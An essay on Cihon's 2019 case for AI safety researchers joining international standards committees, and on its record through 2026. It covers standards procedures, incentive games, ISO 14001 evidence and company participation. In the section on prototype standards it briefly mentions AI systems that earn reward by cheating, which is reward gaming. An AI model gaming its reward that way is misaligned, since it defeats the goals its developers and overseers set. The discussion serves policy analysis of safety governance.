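# The early case for AI safety engagement in international standards, and its record to 2026

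## What international standards are and who writes them

A technical standard is a published, agreed rule or guide for a product or for the way an organisation works. Following one is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. The three bodies that matter most for artificial intelligence (AI) are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the Standards Association of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Their committees of experts write standards for use across the world, and have been writing them for AI since 2016. Between 2019 and 2021, a handful of AI policy researchers argued that this work could spread safe ways of building AI worldwide and help rival states coordinate. They urged AI researchers and companies to join the committees early.

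These researchers worked at three institutes. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, studied threats to humanity's long-term future until it closed in April 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was a group inside FHI in 2019, when it produced the fullest early version of the argument, Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance*. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 at Georgetown University in Washington, where it still advises policymakers on technology and national security.

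### Products and processes

Wi-Fi works because of a product standard. A laptop from one maker connects to a router from another because both makers followed IEEE 802.11, which sets out how such devices establish a connection. Nobody needs to police it, since a router that ignored the standard would find few buyers. Product standards can be extremely exact. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), an introduction from a British research body, mentions the US standard for child car seats. It runs to more than 18,000 words and gives the temperature at which testers must wash the dummies' clothes. (That one is binding, because it is part of US law.)

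A process standard covers how an organisation works. The best-known one in computing is ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. It sets requirements for a management system in which the organisation works out what could go wrong with its data, chooses safeguards, makes particular people responsible for them, and checks regularly that they work. It does not specify which encryption software to buy. By 2017 there were nearly 40,000 certificates for it in 159 countries, as Cihon reported, and large cloud companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent had adopted ISO's data security standards. Much of what safety researchers ask of AI developers, such as testing a model before release or keeping a record of failures, is also a way of working, so a process standard is the natural form for it.

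### From proposal to publication

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry 2024), a survey for the Brookings Institution, put their number at 170. Some are government departments, while others, like the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), are private non-profits. The IEC has a similar structure. In 1987 the two organisations set up a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, which has since published some 3,000 standards, including the JPEG image format.

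The current procedures come from ISO/IEC (2026), the first edition to give both organisations a single set of rules. A project starts with a proposal, which can come from a national body, a committee or certain outside organisations. The countries that participate in the relevant committee normally have 12 weeks to vote on it. Approval requires two-thirds of the votes cast, and enough of the countries in favour must nominate experts to do the work. In a committee with 17 or more participating countries, at least five must do so. A vote against counts only if the country gives its reasons.

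The experts then form a working group, or join an existing one, and write a working draft, which they revise until they agree on it. Next the draft goes to the whole committee for comment, usually for eight weeks. This is the main stage for countries to argue about technical content. The committee has to respond to every comment, and it can circulate further drafts if too much remains in dispute.

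When the chair judges that the participating countries have reached consensus, all national bodies, including those that took no part in the work, have 12 weeks to vote on the text. To pass, at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. Abstentions and "no" votes without technical comments do not count. A fairly small minority can therefore stop a draft at this stage if it has technical objections. For example, if 13 of 40 participating countries vote against, and the other 27 and 10 non-participating countries vote in favour, the draft meets the first threshold (27 of 40 is 67.5%) but fails the second (13 of 50 is 26%).

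A draft that passes without needing technical changes goes straight to publication. If it needs them, the revised text usually goes to a final six-week vote under the same two thresholds, and nobody may change its technical content at that stage. Publication follows within six weeks.

Developing a standard takes about three years. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final voting stage within 36 months, though a committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months. Even small projects can be given the full 36 months. In April 2024 the AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), allowed that long for an amendment to its standard on AI terminology, with a draft for comment due in October 2025 and publication in October 2026. That is slow for a field in which developers release new models every few months. Committees can move faster by publishing a Technical Specification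 while a subject is still developing, or a Publicly Available Specification when the market needs something urgently.

### Who may speak and who may vote

Each country has one vote in JTC 1 and its subcommittees. A country that joins a committee as a participating member must vote and contribute. A country that joins as an observer may attend meetings and comment, and it also votes on the two late drafts that go to every national body.

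National bodies individually appoint the experts who write the text. In a working group, these experts act in a personal capacity, so an engineer nominated by ANSI does not speak for the United States. Experts usually join through their country's mirror committee, which chooses experts and decides the national vote. ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was an open call for such experts. Someone not put forward by a national body or outside organisation can attend a working group only as a guest, for at most two meetings.

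Outside organisations can also take part as liaisons. A category A liaison may comment on drafts, nominate experts and propose new standards, but it has no vote. Category B is for intergovernmental organisations that only want to follow the work. A category C liaison takes part in a single working group. Admission requires a two-thirds vote of the participating countries. Applicants must also be non-profits, so an AI company cannot become a liaison and has to send people through a national body or an association that has liaison status.

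Participation is formally open, but the Ada Lovelace Institute lists obstacles for newcomers: membership fees, drafts that the public usually cannot see, and finished standards that cost hundreds of pounds to read. People with the right technical knowledge also tend to work in industry.

In these committees, "consensus" means general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to take everyone's views into account. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they do not have to succeed. Objectors can appeal but have no veto. This gives the chair a good deal of discretion, at least until the national votes, which are decided by numerical thresholds.

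The IEEE Standards Association is part of IEEE, a professional association of engineers, and its participants are people and organisations rather than countries. As described by the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, its projects go through broadly the same stages as ISO/IEC's, from proposal and drafting to approval. According to Kerry, individuals can join the working groups for some projects directly, while for others companies, government agencies and universities send representatives. IEEE began its main series of AI standards, the P7000 series, in 2016, with projects on transparency, bias and fail-safe design. A researcher could join the fail-safe design project without asking a national body, but would need a nomination to work on an ISO/IEC text. Governments have more influence over ISO/IEC standards than over IEEE's. Cihon counted this as an advantage for ISO/IEC because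 state involvement had made earlier standards easier to enforce.

### The AI committee, SC 42

The ISO/IEC committee for AI is subcommittee 42 of JTC 1, or SC 42. JTC 1 had produced a vocabulary of AI terms in 1995. At a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, it decided to create a dedicated subcommittee. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. ISO and IEC completed its formal approval that May, after the members had agreed to include societal concerns in the programme, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024).

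ANSI runs the secretariat, which organises meetings, circulates drafts and keeps projects to their deadlines. Wael William Diab, an American, has been chair since the beginning, and ISO lists his term as running to the end of 2027. Under the procedures, both the chair and the secretariat must set national positions aside, and the chair has no vote.

Five permanent working groups do most of the drafting. Their convenors, who lead the discussions, came from five countries in November 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

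| Working group | Subject | Convenor's country |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards, such as terminology and management systems | Canada |
| WG 2 | Data | United States |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness, including robustness and bias | Ireland |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Japan |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | China |

Joint groups with other committees work on shared subjects, including software testing, health informatics and functional safety (keeping the risks from a machine's malfunctions at a tolerable level).

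The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating countries, 16 observers and six published standards. By September 2024 SC 42 had 65 national bodies, more than 800 experts and 32 published documents, with another 44 projects under way. The business plan gives the number of participating countries as both 40 and 45, but only 40 fits the total of 65.

### How a voluntary document gains force

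No standards body can compel anyone to follow its documents. Pressure to comply comes from outside, most directly from law. A regulator can write a standard into its rules by reference, as the US Department of Energy did in 2023 with an ISO method for testing industrial pumps. US federal policy directs agencies to use voluntary consensus standards unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Members of the World Trade Organization have also agreed to base their technical regulations for products on international standards where suitable ones exist.

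Governments can also require their contractors to follow standards. At the US Department of Defense, a project manager who wants this cites the standard in the request for proposals, puts it in the contract and later uses it to judge the contractor's performance. Large companies make similar demands of their suppliers, and a small firm that wants the business has little choice but to comply. A court may treat a standard as evidence of what reasonable care requires, and following one can lower a firm's insurance premiums, but it doesn't guarantee protection if something goes wrong.

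Buyers and regulators then need to know who complies. In certification, an auditor (usually independent) attests that an organisation or product meets a standard. Cihon put the full cost of certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, at more than $100,000 per facility in some cases, yet organisations held over 360,000 certificates in 2017. A certificate for a process standard does not guarantee the result. Under ISO/IEC 27001, it attests that a company runs the required security system, but it does not prove that attackers cannot get in.

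The European Union formally links standards to law through harmonised standards. These are European standards that the European Commission requests from Europe's standards bodies and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding EU law, but it can instead prove compliance in another way.

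## The 2019 argument for taking part, premise by premise

Peter Cihon was a research affiliate at GovAI when he published *Standards for AI Governance* in April 2019. He mixed argument, survey and practical advice, and never set his case out step by step. Put in order, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI creates risks that countries need to manage together, and countries competing for the AI industry may let their own rules weaken.
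2. International standards bodies give technical experts unusual influence and have working procedures for settling disagreements among them.
3. Trade law, national law, public purchasing and multinational companies carry international standards around the world.
4. Left alone, the AI committees will write standards that help markets work or address ethical concerns, and will neglect the safety of advanced research.
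5. Joining early is better than joining late, because AI standards will become more political, as mobile-phone standards did.

Therefore AI labs and researchers should start taking part now.

The premises don't fully support each other. Cihon thought the committees would neglect the safety of basic research, but the forces that spread standards internationally act mostly on things that companies sell, and the safety of basic research is not one of them.

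### Why countries would need common rules

In 2018 and 2019, governments were publishing national AI strategies with incentives to speed up development at home. Cihon worried that they would not strengthen oversight at the same pace, because a lab facing strict rules in one country could threaten to move to another, a problem known as a race to the bottom. He was concerned about harms ranging from biased systems to threats to human survival.

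He conceded in a footnote that researchers rarely observe such races in practice, since policies and corporate investments are slow to change. He thought AI would be different because so much was at stake. This part of the case depends on that forecast, which may be right, but he offered no evidence for it.

Even if countries need common rules, they could write them outside ISO. Cihon accepted that a specialised treaty organisation, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, might suit AI well. But private groups that want to change international rules tend to get further when they work with states inside existing institutions. A future agency could also take over whatever standards the committees had written by then.

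He expected standards to build trust as well as spread good practice. If a lab publicly commits to a known standard, its rivals learn something about how it works without seeing its research. He valued this partial openness because full publication could be dangerous (OpenAI had just limited its release of the language model GPT-2 for that reason). Modest agreements can also lead to bigger ones. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer gave states a framework for the later Montreal Protocol, which countries around the world adopted and enforced.

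As a side effect, standards make AI cheaper to build and to sell across borders, which attracts investment and could speed up the race that worried Cihon. He replied that safety standards and greater trust could offset this. He also made the more convincing point that the committees would produce efficiency standards whether or not anyone concerned about safety took part, so staying away would not slow anything down.

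### What an expert can do in a committee

Anyone who wants to change a draft standard generally has to give technical reasons. Cihon argued that a single researcher could therefore have a large effect, and compared standards committees with other routes to influence. Testimony to a legislature often changes nothing. United Nations groups of governmental experts only give advice. An expert who takes a job at a regulator gains real power but has to give up research. A researcher on a standards committee can keep doing research while helping to write rules that companies, and sometimes courts and regulators, will apply.

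He did not think this made the process neutral. A standard usually has more than one technically sound version, and different companies and countries gain from each.

A more serious difficulty is that experts may have few workable methods to agree on. Consensus procedures work well when several groups each have a workable method and need to choose one or combine them. Cihon noted that experts had not yet started trying to reach consensus on safe research procedures for advanced AI. He hoped that the committees could help decide which research was mature enough to go into a standard, but if little of it is, good procedures for reaching agreement will not help much.

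### Four kinds of standard

Whether a standard spreads by itself depends on whose interest it serves. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, distinguished two kinds of externalities, which are effects of one party's choice on others. A network externality arises when people benefit from making the same choice. For example, a phone becomes more useful as more people own phones it can call. Pollution is an example of the traditional kind. A factory saves money by polluting, and its neighbours are harmed.

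Cihon distinguished two types of standard, network and enforced. Firms adopt a network standard in their own interest because others use it. An enforced standard limits harm to others, so somebody outside the firm has to reward compliance or check it. He then divided each type into product and process standards, which gives four categories.

| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Dimensions of shipping containers (ISO 668), which let the same container travel anywhere | Quality management (ISO 9001), which shows foreign buyers that a supplier works in a consistent way |
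| Enforced | Forest Stewardship Council rules for paper from sustainable sources, which independent certifiers check along the supply chain | Functional safety of road vehicles (ISO 26262), which manufacturers need in order to meet safety regulations and import criteria |

The boundaries between the categories are debatable. Cihon classed the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 as a network-process standard, reasoning that firms adopt such practices to become more competitive. But a data breach at a cloud company also harms its customers, which looks more like pollution than like an incompatible phone.

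He also sorted the AI standards under development in January 2019. Of the 17 projects in his chart, 12 were network standards, covering subjects such as terminology and the accuracy of face recognition. Three were enforced process standards, which dealt with data about children and students, data about employees, and the ethics of "nudging", or designing systems to steer people's behaviour. None of them dealt with the safety of AI research. This was his best evidence that the committees would neglect the subject if left alone, although SC 42 had been meeting for only nine months.

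### The two games behind the typology

Game theory explains why the two types of standard behave differently. Cihon named the relevant games, following Abbott and Snidal, but gave no payoffs, so the numbers below are only illustrations. In each cell, the first number is what the player on the left gets and the second is what the player at the top gets.

Network standards are a coordination game. For example, when two firms each choose a data format, their products work together only if both choose the same one.

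| | Firm 2 picks format A | Firm 2 picks format B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 picks format A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Firm 1 picks format B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Firm 1 prefers A and Firm 2 prefers B, so they may argue for a long time. A standards body helps by giving them a place to decide. Once they have agreed on A, neither firm needs an inspector to make it comply, because switching alone would cut Firm 1's payoff from 3 to 0 and Firm 2's from 2 to 0.

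Enforced standards are a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI labs can each follow a costly safety procedure or skip it to move faster.

| | Lab 2 follows the procedure | Lab 2 skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 follows the procedure | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab 1 skips it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab 2 follows the procedure, Lab 1 gets 4 by skipping it and 3 by following it. If Lab 2 skips it, Lab 1 gets 1 by skipping it and 0 by following it. Skipping is better either way, and the same is true for Lab 2. Both labs therefore skip it and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each would get if both followed it. Publishing a standard does not change these payoffs.

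Outside pressure can change these payoffs. Suppose customers or regulators find out with probability *p* when a lab skips the procedure, and the lab then loses 2 points. Skipping now gives the lab an average of 4 − 2*p* points against a careful rival and 1 − 2*p* against a careless one, while following still gives it 3 and 0. So following is better in both cases when *p* is above one half. With a penalty of only 1 point, following would be no better than skipping even if detection were certain. An enforced standard therefore needs a large enough penalty for skipping, or reward for following, and checks good enough to make that penalty or reward likely.

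People who doubt that safety standards can work among competing AI developers usually point to the outcome worth 0 to the careful lab and 4 to the careless one. In a 2022 discussion of *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, an essay on "transformative" AI, one commenter feared that standards could slow the most responsible developers and let one of the least responsible win. Another replied that leading companies would be under public scrutiny and would want to be seen taking part. That incentive depends on the public being able to tell who is complying.

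### How standards travel, and where they stop

Laws, purchasing rules and supply contracts can all push companies to follow a standard, and trade agreements push countries towards the international version. Cihon emphasized the role of multinational companies. When a large market makes a standard compulsory, a multinational may find it cheaper to comply everywhere than to run a different system in each country. It then has a reason to lobby other governments for the same rule, since its local competitors would otherwise have lower costs. After the United States regulated chemicals that damage the ozone layer, for example, the American manufacturer DuPont pressed for a global ban. In 2019 the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, seemed to be spreading in a similar way. Many of the leading AI labs belonged to multinationals, so one big country making an AI standard compulsory might be enough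 to start the same process.

But nearly all of these mechanisms depend on a sale. A company buying cloud services can ask to see a security certificate before it signs, and a customs authority can turn away a car that fails a safety test. No sale is involved when a lab decides whether to run a risky experiment, and the experiment may never lead to a product. In the terms of the second game, customers are unlikely to find out about the experiment and could impose little or no penalty if they did. The trade rules do not help either, because they cover only products and the processes related to them.

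Cihon wrote that it is harder to create an incentive to follow a standard the further an activity is from an ordinary market transaction. He concluded that an enforced process standard for safety in basic research was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by the AI community. He knew of no precedent for such a standard. Functional safety standards apply to the software in nuclear reactors and to the development of self-driving cars, but they do not directly govern cutting-edge research.

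This is the weakest step in the argument. International standards have an impressive record where buyers, regulators or the firms themselves want them, but Cihon wanted to extend them to an area where he had just explained that this demand is weak. He suggested two other sources of pressure. Campaigners could reward responsible labs with a better public reputation, and talented researchers could prefer to work for them. Both might matter to an AI lab, which competes hard for staff, but both again depend on outsiders knowing what happens inside the lab.

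### Why early, and why 5G

The main reason for urgency was to join before the politics hardened, and Cihon used 5G mobile networks as an example of hardened politics. Europe and the United States had used incompatible standards for 3G. For 4G, the LTE standard faced competition before it dominated the world market. By the time of 5G, the value of a single global standard was clear, and companies fought over its contents in 3GPP, the standards body that had produced LTE.

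Much of the money was in patents, because a company collects fees when a standard includes technology it owns. Cihon cited an estimate that the American firm Qualcomm held about 15% of 5G patents and Chinese companies, led by Huawei, about 10%. 3GPP also chose the coding method Huawei supported over competing methods for part of the signal between phones and the network. In 2018 the United States blocked a foreign takeover of Qualcomm, partly out of concern that the deal would give China more influence over 5G standards.

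Cihon expected AI to go the same way, more slowly. In the short term less money depended on AI standards, and fewer people were paying attention to them. But both the US and Chinese governments had declared international AI standards a priority, and once one country tries to shape a standard, others have reason to follow. He gave the example of American machine-tool makers, who made no attempt to influence the standards for their products and declined badly under foreign competition. Their German and Italian rivals took part and stayed strong. (One industry's history is thin evidence, since a great deal else separated the American firms from the European ones.)

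In July 2019 he restated the case in a blog post for the United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance*. He wrote that China and the United States had both wanted to lead SC 42, and that its American leadership and opening meeting in Beijing were a compromise between them. The chair, though American, worked for Huawei. Great-power politics was therefore part of SC 42 from the start, which makes the window look narrower.

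The comparison with 5G has another weakness. Telecoms companies were in a coordination game with unequal payoffs, in which they all wanted an agreement but disagreed about which one. Rules for safe research are a prisoner's dilemma, where the danger is that nobody will want to be bound. Joining early helps a participant influence which of two formats is chosen, but it does less to make a reluctant lab comply.

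Cihon also argued that standards were quick for international governance. UNU says a standard normally takes at most four years from the start of a project to publication, which fits ISO and IEC's own time limit. By contrast, the OECD's privacy principles took nearly 40 years to gain real force. The comparison is a little unfair, since a published standard has no more force than a published principle until someone requires it. The four years also leave out any time before someone proposes the standard.

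### Two prototype standards

Cihon sketched two standards that he thought safety researchers should work towards. One was a process standard for safe AI research, which could begin as a checklist. Before starting a project, researchers would record exactly what the system was supposed to do, what they had done to make it robust, and how they would monitor and control it. These three categories came from the safety team at the AI company DeepMind, which called them specification, robustness and assurance.

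The checklist could then grow into a family of standards. One would define high-risk projects, or sort projects into several tiers of risk, as functional safety standards already do. Another would list the best practices and precautions required in each tier, and others would cover certification and monitoring. In the most developed version, an outside body would certify labs and verify their compliance, possibly by monitoring in real time how their researchers used large amounts of computing hardware. Cihon acknowledged that enforcement of this kind might be new. It is also how the proposal would detect violations, since a lab can easily fill in a checklist and ignore it, but large computing jobs are hard to hide from someone watching the machines.

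One objection is that nobody in 2019 knew how to make very advanced AI safe, so a standard would have had little to contain. Cihon replied that researchers had at least described some of the problems, such as systems that earn their reward by cheating or that behave badly in situations unlike their training. He acknowledged that practices for dealing with these problems were tentative and incomplete, but argued that spreading them would still help because many labs trying to build advanced AI had no focus on safety at all. This is a reasonable case for using a standard to bring the worst labs up to the level of the better ones, but it leaves open whether the better ones are safe.

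The other prototype was a standard for measuring what AI systems can do. Researchers already compared systems on shared tests, or benchmarks. ImageNet tested image recognition and had helped drive the rise of deep learning, and GLUE combined nine tasks in language understanding. Cihon wanted a broader framework that everyone would apply in the same way. It could show which systems were dangerous enough to need stricter precautions, and give states something definite to refer to in an agreement. ISO had done similar work on climate change, with standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions that support the Paris Agreement. But general capability, unlike carbon dioxide, is not a well-understood quantity. Cihon accepted that a measurement standard could not come before the fundamental research.

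Neither prototype was ready for SC 42, and he suggested that early trials of the safety standard might go better elsewhere, with help from groups such as OpenAI and GovAI. This weakens the case for urgency somewhat. A safety researcher joining SC 42 in 2019 could mainly gain experience, contacts and a place from which to propose a new working group later.

### What he asked labs and researchers to do

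The most direct of Cihon's four recommendations was to join the existing standards work. Influence in a standards body takes technical expertise, money, up-to-date information and knowledge of how the institution works. The AI community had the first two but lacked the other two because few leading labs were taking part. He advised labs to develop this knowledge in-house or find partners who had it, and he advised researchers to join their national mirror committees. He preferred SC 42 to IEEE for long-term work, in part because he could find no government regulation that made an IEEE standard compulsory. SC 42's most useful project for labs and researchers was a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, the kind of system behind most modern AI. At IEEE, he picked out the standards on transparency and fail-safe design. He also suggested that the Partnership on AI, a forum founded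 by leading AI companies, apply to become a liaison.

A second route was to write standards privately and transfer them to ISO afterwards. The C programming language came from Bell Laboratories, and the PDF format from Adobe, before ISO adopted them. Microsoft did the same with its Open XML document format, and placed its own experts on several national committees to help it through. JTC 1 has a formal procedure in which an approved organisation submits a finished specification for the national bodies to vote on, and more than a hundred standards have arrived that way. The advantage for safety researchers is that a small group who already agree can do the drafting. But C, PDF and Open XML are all languages or file formats, which belong in the network-product box. They show that ISO will accept outside work, but are little evidence that firms would then follow a costly safety procedure.

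He also called for more research on what safety standards should contain and how to get them adopted. For each proposed standard, he wanted researchers to work out which firms or states might adopt it first and what would make others follow. He advised them to skip subjects where companies and governments already have good reasons to want safety, such as self-driving cars, and to work on subjects that would otherwise be neglected.

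His last recommendation was to use standards to change the culture of AI development. People who repeat a safety routine may come to treat it as a normal part of the job. For instance, a software package could require researchers to describe a model's risks and their planned precautions before training begins. This is the only mechanism in the report that reaches basic research without relying on customers or inspectors. It is also the most speculative, since people get used to clicking through forms without thinking about them.

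### What ISO 14001 achieved, and other limits

The environmental management standard ISO 14001 was Cihon's main example of a voluntary standard that leads firms to spend money on reducing harm to others. In 2017 there were about 360,000 certificates across 171 countries. Firms accept the regular, intensive audits it requires because a certificate improves their reputation with environmental regulators. The standard had been especially effective at spreading better practices to middling firms, which did not otherwise compete on their environmental record. Cihon added that it had clearly not solved the larger environmental problems, and that people should expect similarly limited results from AI standards.

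ISO 14001 has remained popular. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 676,232 certificates for 2024. This is nearly double the 2017 figure, but the two are not directly comparable because the survey's method changed in 2018, according to a footnote in the German environment agency's chart *Weltweite Anzahl an ISO 14001 Zertifikaten* (Umweltbundesamt, 2025).

Research on whether certified firms pollute less is mixed. Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, reviewed 94 studies from the standard's first two decades. The findings often contradicted one another, and the reviewers thought the literature as a whole leaned towards optimistic results. Critical studies had found that the standard had little connection with daily work at many certified organisations.

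Later evidence is more favourable. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) followed 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022 and compared them by the share of their sites that held a certificate. Its estimates imply that a company with every site certified used about 16% less energy per unit of output in the short run than an otherwise similar company with none. The fully certified company also emitted about 13% less greenhouse gas per unit of energy, although the non-renewable energy it used was no cleaner. The same paper lists 16 earlier studies that relied on measured pollution or energy use. By a rough count, eight reported improvements, six found no significant difference and two had mixed results.

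A standard's effects also seem to depend on enforcement. EVS's *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions*, an article from the Estonian standards body, describes a study of 83 countries over more than two decades. Countries with more certificates had lower emissions relative to the size of their economies, and the results were best where governments could better enforce their rules. Such countries may also have cut emissions for other reasons. Still, the finding fits the prisoner's dilemma, in which a standard does little unless somebody enforces it.

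ISO 14001 shows that a voluntary process standard can reach hundreds of thousands of organisations and probably improves the behaviour of some of them, which is a narrower claim than its certificate count suggests. An average improvement is worth having for pollution, but it would be less reassuring for the most extreme risks Cihon had in mind, where a single careless lab could do the damage.

He listed other limits himself. In UNU, he warned that malicious actors could ignore a voluntary standard, and that safety standards might come slowly or never because business prioritizes the standards it needs for trade. He also expected politics to make the committees harder to use. By 2022, in a comment on *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety*, he had added that it is "difficult" to influence "the vanguard" through standards, which usually spread practices that the leading developers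 have worked out to everyone else. He still thought safety standards worthwhile, but using them to change what the leaders do would depart from that pattern.

### What can be checked

Cihon's forecasts and his advice are easy to confuse. For example, he urged the labs to join the committees but never predicted that they would. In the list below, a prediction is something he expected to happen, a condition is something he expected only if others acted first, and a recommendation is something he wanted people to do.

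| Expectation | Kind |
|---|---|
| Many governments, including those of the United States and China, will take part in international AI standards work | Prediction |
| That work will become more political over time | Prediction |
| A standard will normally be published within four years of the project's start | Prediction |
| Standards that help companies trade and cut costs will spread with little outside help | Prediction |
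| A standard for safety in basic AI research will probably not appear unless the AI community makes a concerted effort | Prediction |
| If AI researchers join the committees, they can influence what the standards contain | Condition |
| If a large market makes an AI standard compulsory, multinationals will tend to follow it elsewhere and other countries will face pressure to adopt it | Condition |
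| If rival labs and states adopt common standards, they will trust each other more and find further agreements easier | Condition |
| AI labs should build up expertise in standards, and researchers should join SC 42's mirror committees and IEEE's working groups | Recommendation |
| The Partnership on AI should become a liaison | Recommendation |
| AI organisations should develop some safety standards privately and then transfer them to ISO | Recommendation |

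## Whether safety researchers and AI companies joined the committees

In April 2019, most of the organisations Cihon wanted on the committees had not joined. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft belonged to the American mirror committee for SC 42, and none belonged to the British one. He also wrote that very few people from leading organisations had volunteered for the working groups behind IEEE's P7000 series. His evidence for this was weaker, since he relied on observations of one group and an interview with the chair of another.

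He thought the AI community treated standards as a job for later. OpenAI's charter mentioned sharing research on standards, but in the context of a future when it would publish less of its other work. The Partnership on AI was developing best practices rather than formal standards.

By 2026, at least one researcher from an AI safety organisation was editing a draft of an international standard, but OpenAI and Anthropic still did not appear on the main public membership lists.

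### The companies

The American mirror committee belongs to the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), a standards developer accredited by ANSI. The committee's web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, listed 42 participants in April 2024. The list included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia and IBM, and companies that mainly use AI, such as Visa and the tractor maker John Deere. It did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

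Google was also missing from the 2024 list, which is odd because a later page, INCITS's *AI*, lists a Google employee as the committee's vice chair. Google may have left and rejoined, or the 2024 list may have been incomplete. If it was incomplete, it is also weaker evidence that the other three companies stayed away. The later page lists a Microsoft employee as the committee's international representative, so it seems clear that employees of the two companies Cihon found there in 2019 have since taken senior posts.

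Participation at IEEE has changed less. In June 2026 IEEE listed 82 members of its AI Standards Committee, which is responsible for standards on machine learning and the data it uses. Three members came from Alibaba, two from Huawei, and one each from Nvidia and the Shanghai AI Lab. No member listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta as an affiliation, although 14 said they were independent and three left the space blank. The P7000 projects have their own working groups, so this list doesn't directly update what Cihon reported about them.

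The same companies were much readier to work with the US government. In February 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance, set up an AI safety consortium with more than 200 members, including all the companies in the table below (Insurance Journal, 2024). In April 2026 NIST still listed OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft as members, along with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Consortium members advise NIST but do not vote on international standards, so membership is not the kind of participation Cihon had asked for.

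| Company | American mirror committee for SC 42 | NIST consortium, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Member in 2019; missing from the 2024 list; later supplied the vice chair | Member |
| Microsoft | Member in 2019 and 2024; later supplied the international representative | Member |
| Amazon | Member in 2024, through Amazon Web Services | Member |
| Meta | Not on the 2024 list | Member |
| OpenAI | Not on the 2024 list | Member |
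| Anthropic | Not on the 2024 list | Member |

In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) is the Forum's response to NIST's plans for a standard on testing AI systems. The Forum wanted the draft to be clearer about how hard it is to specify the capabilities and risks of advanced general-purpose models. It added that the leading developers' own safety policies often involve far more detailed work on how a model might cause harm.

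In June 2026 INCITS, a formal standards committee, invited experts to help write a framework for managing the risks specific to frontier AI, according to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project and was due to chair a public discussion of it that July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The project is American and began seven years after Cihon's report, but it is the clearest case so far of frontier developers supporting formal standards work on the most serious risks from their own systems. But they have not settled on this route. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a separate standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

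Safety researchers and AI companies could have a larger presence at SC 42 than is publicly known. ISO's public page lists the committee's chair, member countries and liaisons, but not the hundreds of experts who write the texts. An OpenAI employee could be working on a draft through another country's committee without outsiders knowing. It is also unclear whether any leading AI company has joined the British committee since 2019.

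### The Partnership on AI and the other liaisons

The Partnership on AI became a liaison, as Cihon had recommended. ISO had listed it in category A by December 2020 and still did in June 2026. It is unknown whether his report influenced this, and the list does not show how often the Partnership has commented on drafts or nominated experts.

In December 2020 the Partnership was one of eight outside organisations in category A. By June 2026 there were 26, including UNESCO, the World Trade Organization and the film and television engineers' society, and three more had category C status. MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared tests for AI systems, is the newcomer closest to AI development. It attended an SC 42 meeting in Sydney and said it was increasingly involved in the committee's technical work. Two standards on AI testing now refer to its benchmarks.

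The list includes no organisation devoted mainly to catastrophic risks from AI, nor does it include the Frontier Model Forum. A non-profit could fill this gap fairly easily, since a category A liaison can nominate its own experts and does not have to persuade a national committee to send them. It would still need SC 42's participating countries to approve its application.

### The 2022 call and the people who took it up

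In August 2022 the essay *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* renewed the call to bring safety expertise into existing standards bodies. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that has funded and staffed a good deal of AI safety work. The essay listed practices that might be worth standardising and criticised the bodies' lack of transparency.

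In one reply, Seb Krier, an AI policy researcher, wrote that he had not "seen much on standards in EA world since Peter Cihon's excellent paper". This is one reader's impression of what effective altruists were writing, not of who was attending meetings. Still, it suggests that the 2019 report had not started much discussion in the community most likely to act on it.

Cihon, who also replied, liked the list of practices but asked how many safety experts agreed with it. He proposed a regular survey asking them to rate how mature each practice was. Without something like this, a researcher who joins a committee cannot easily show that a proposal represents more than a personal opinion.

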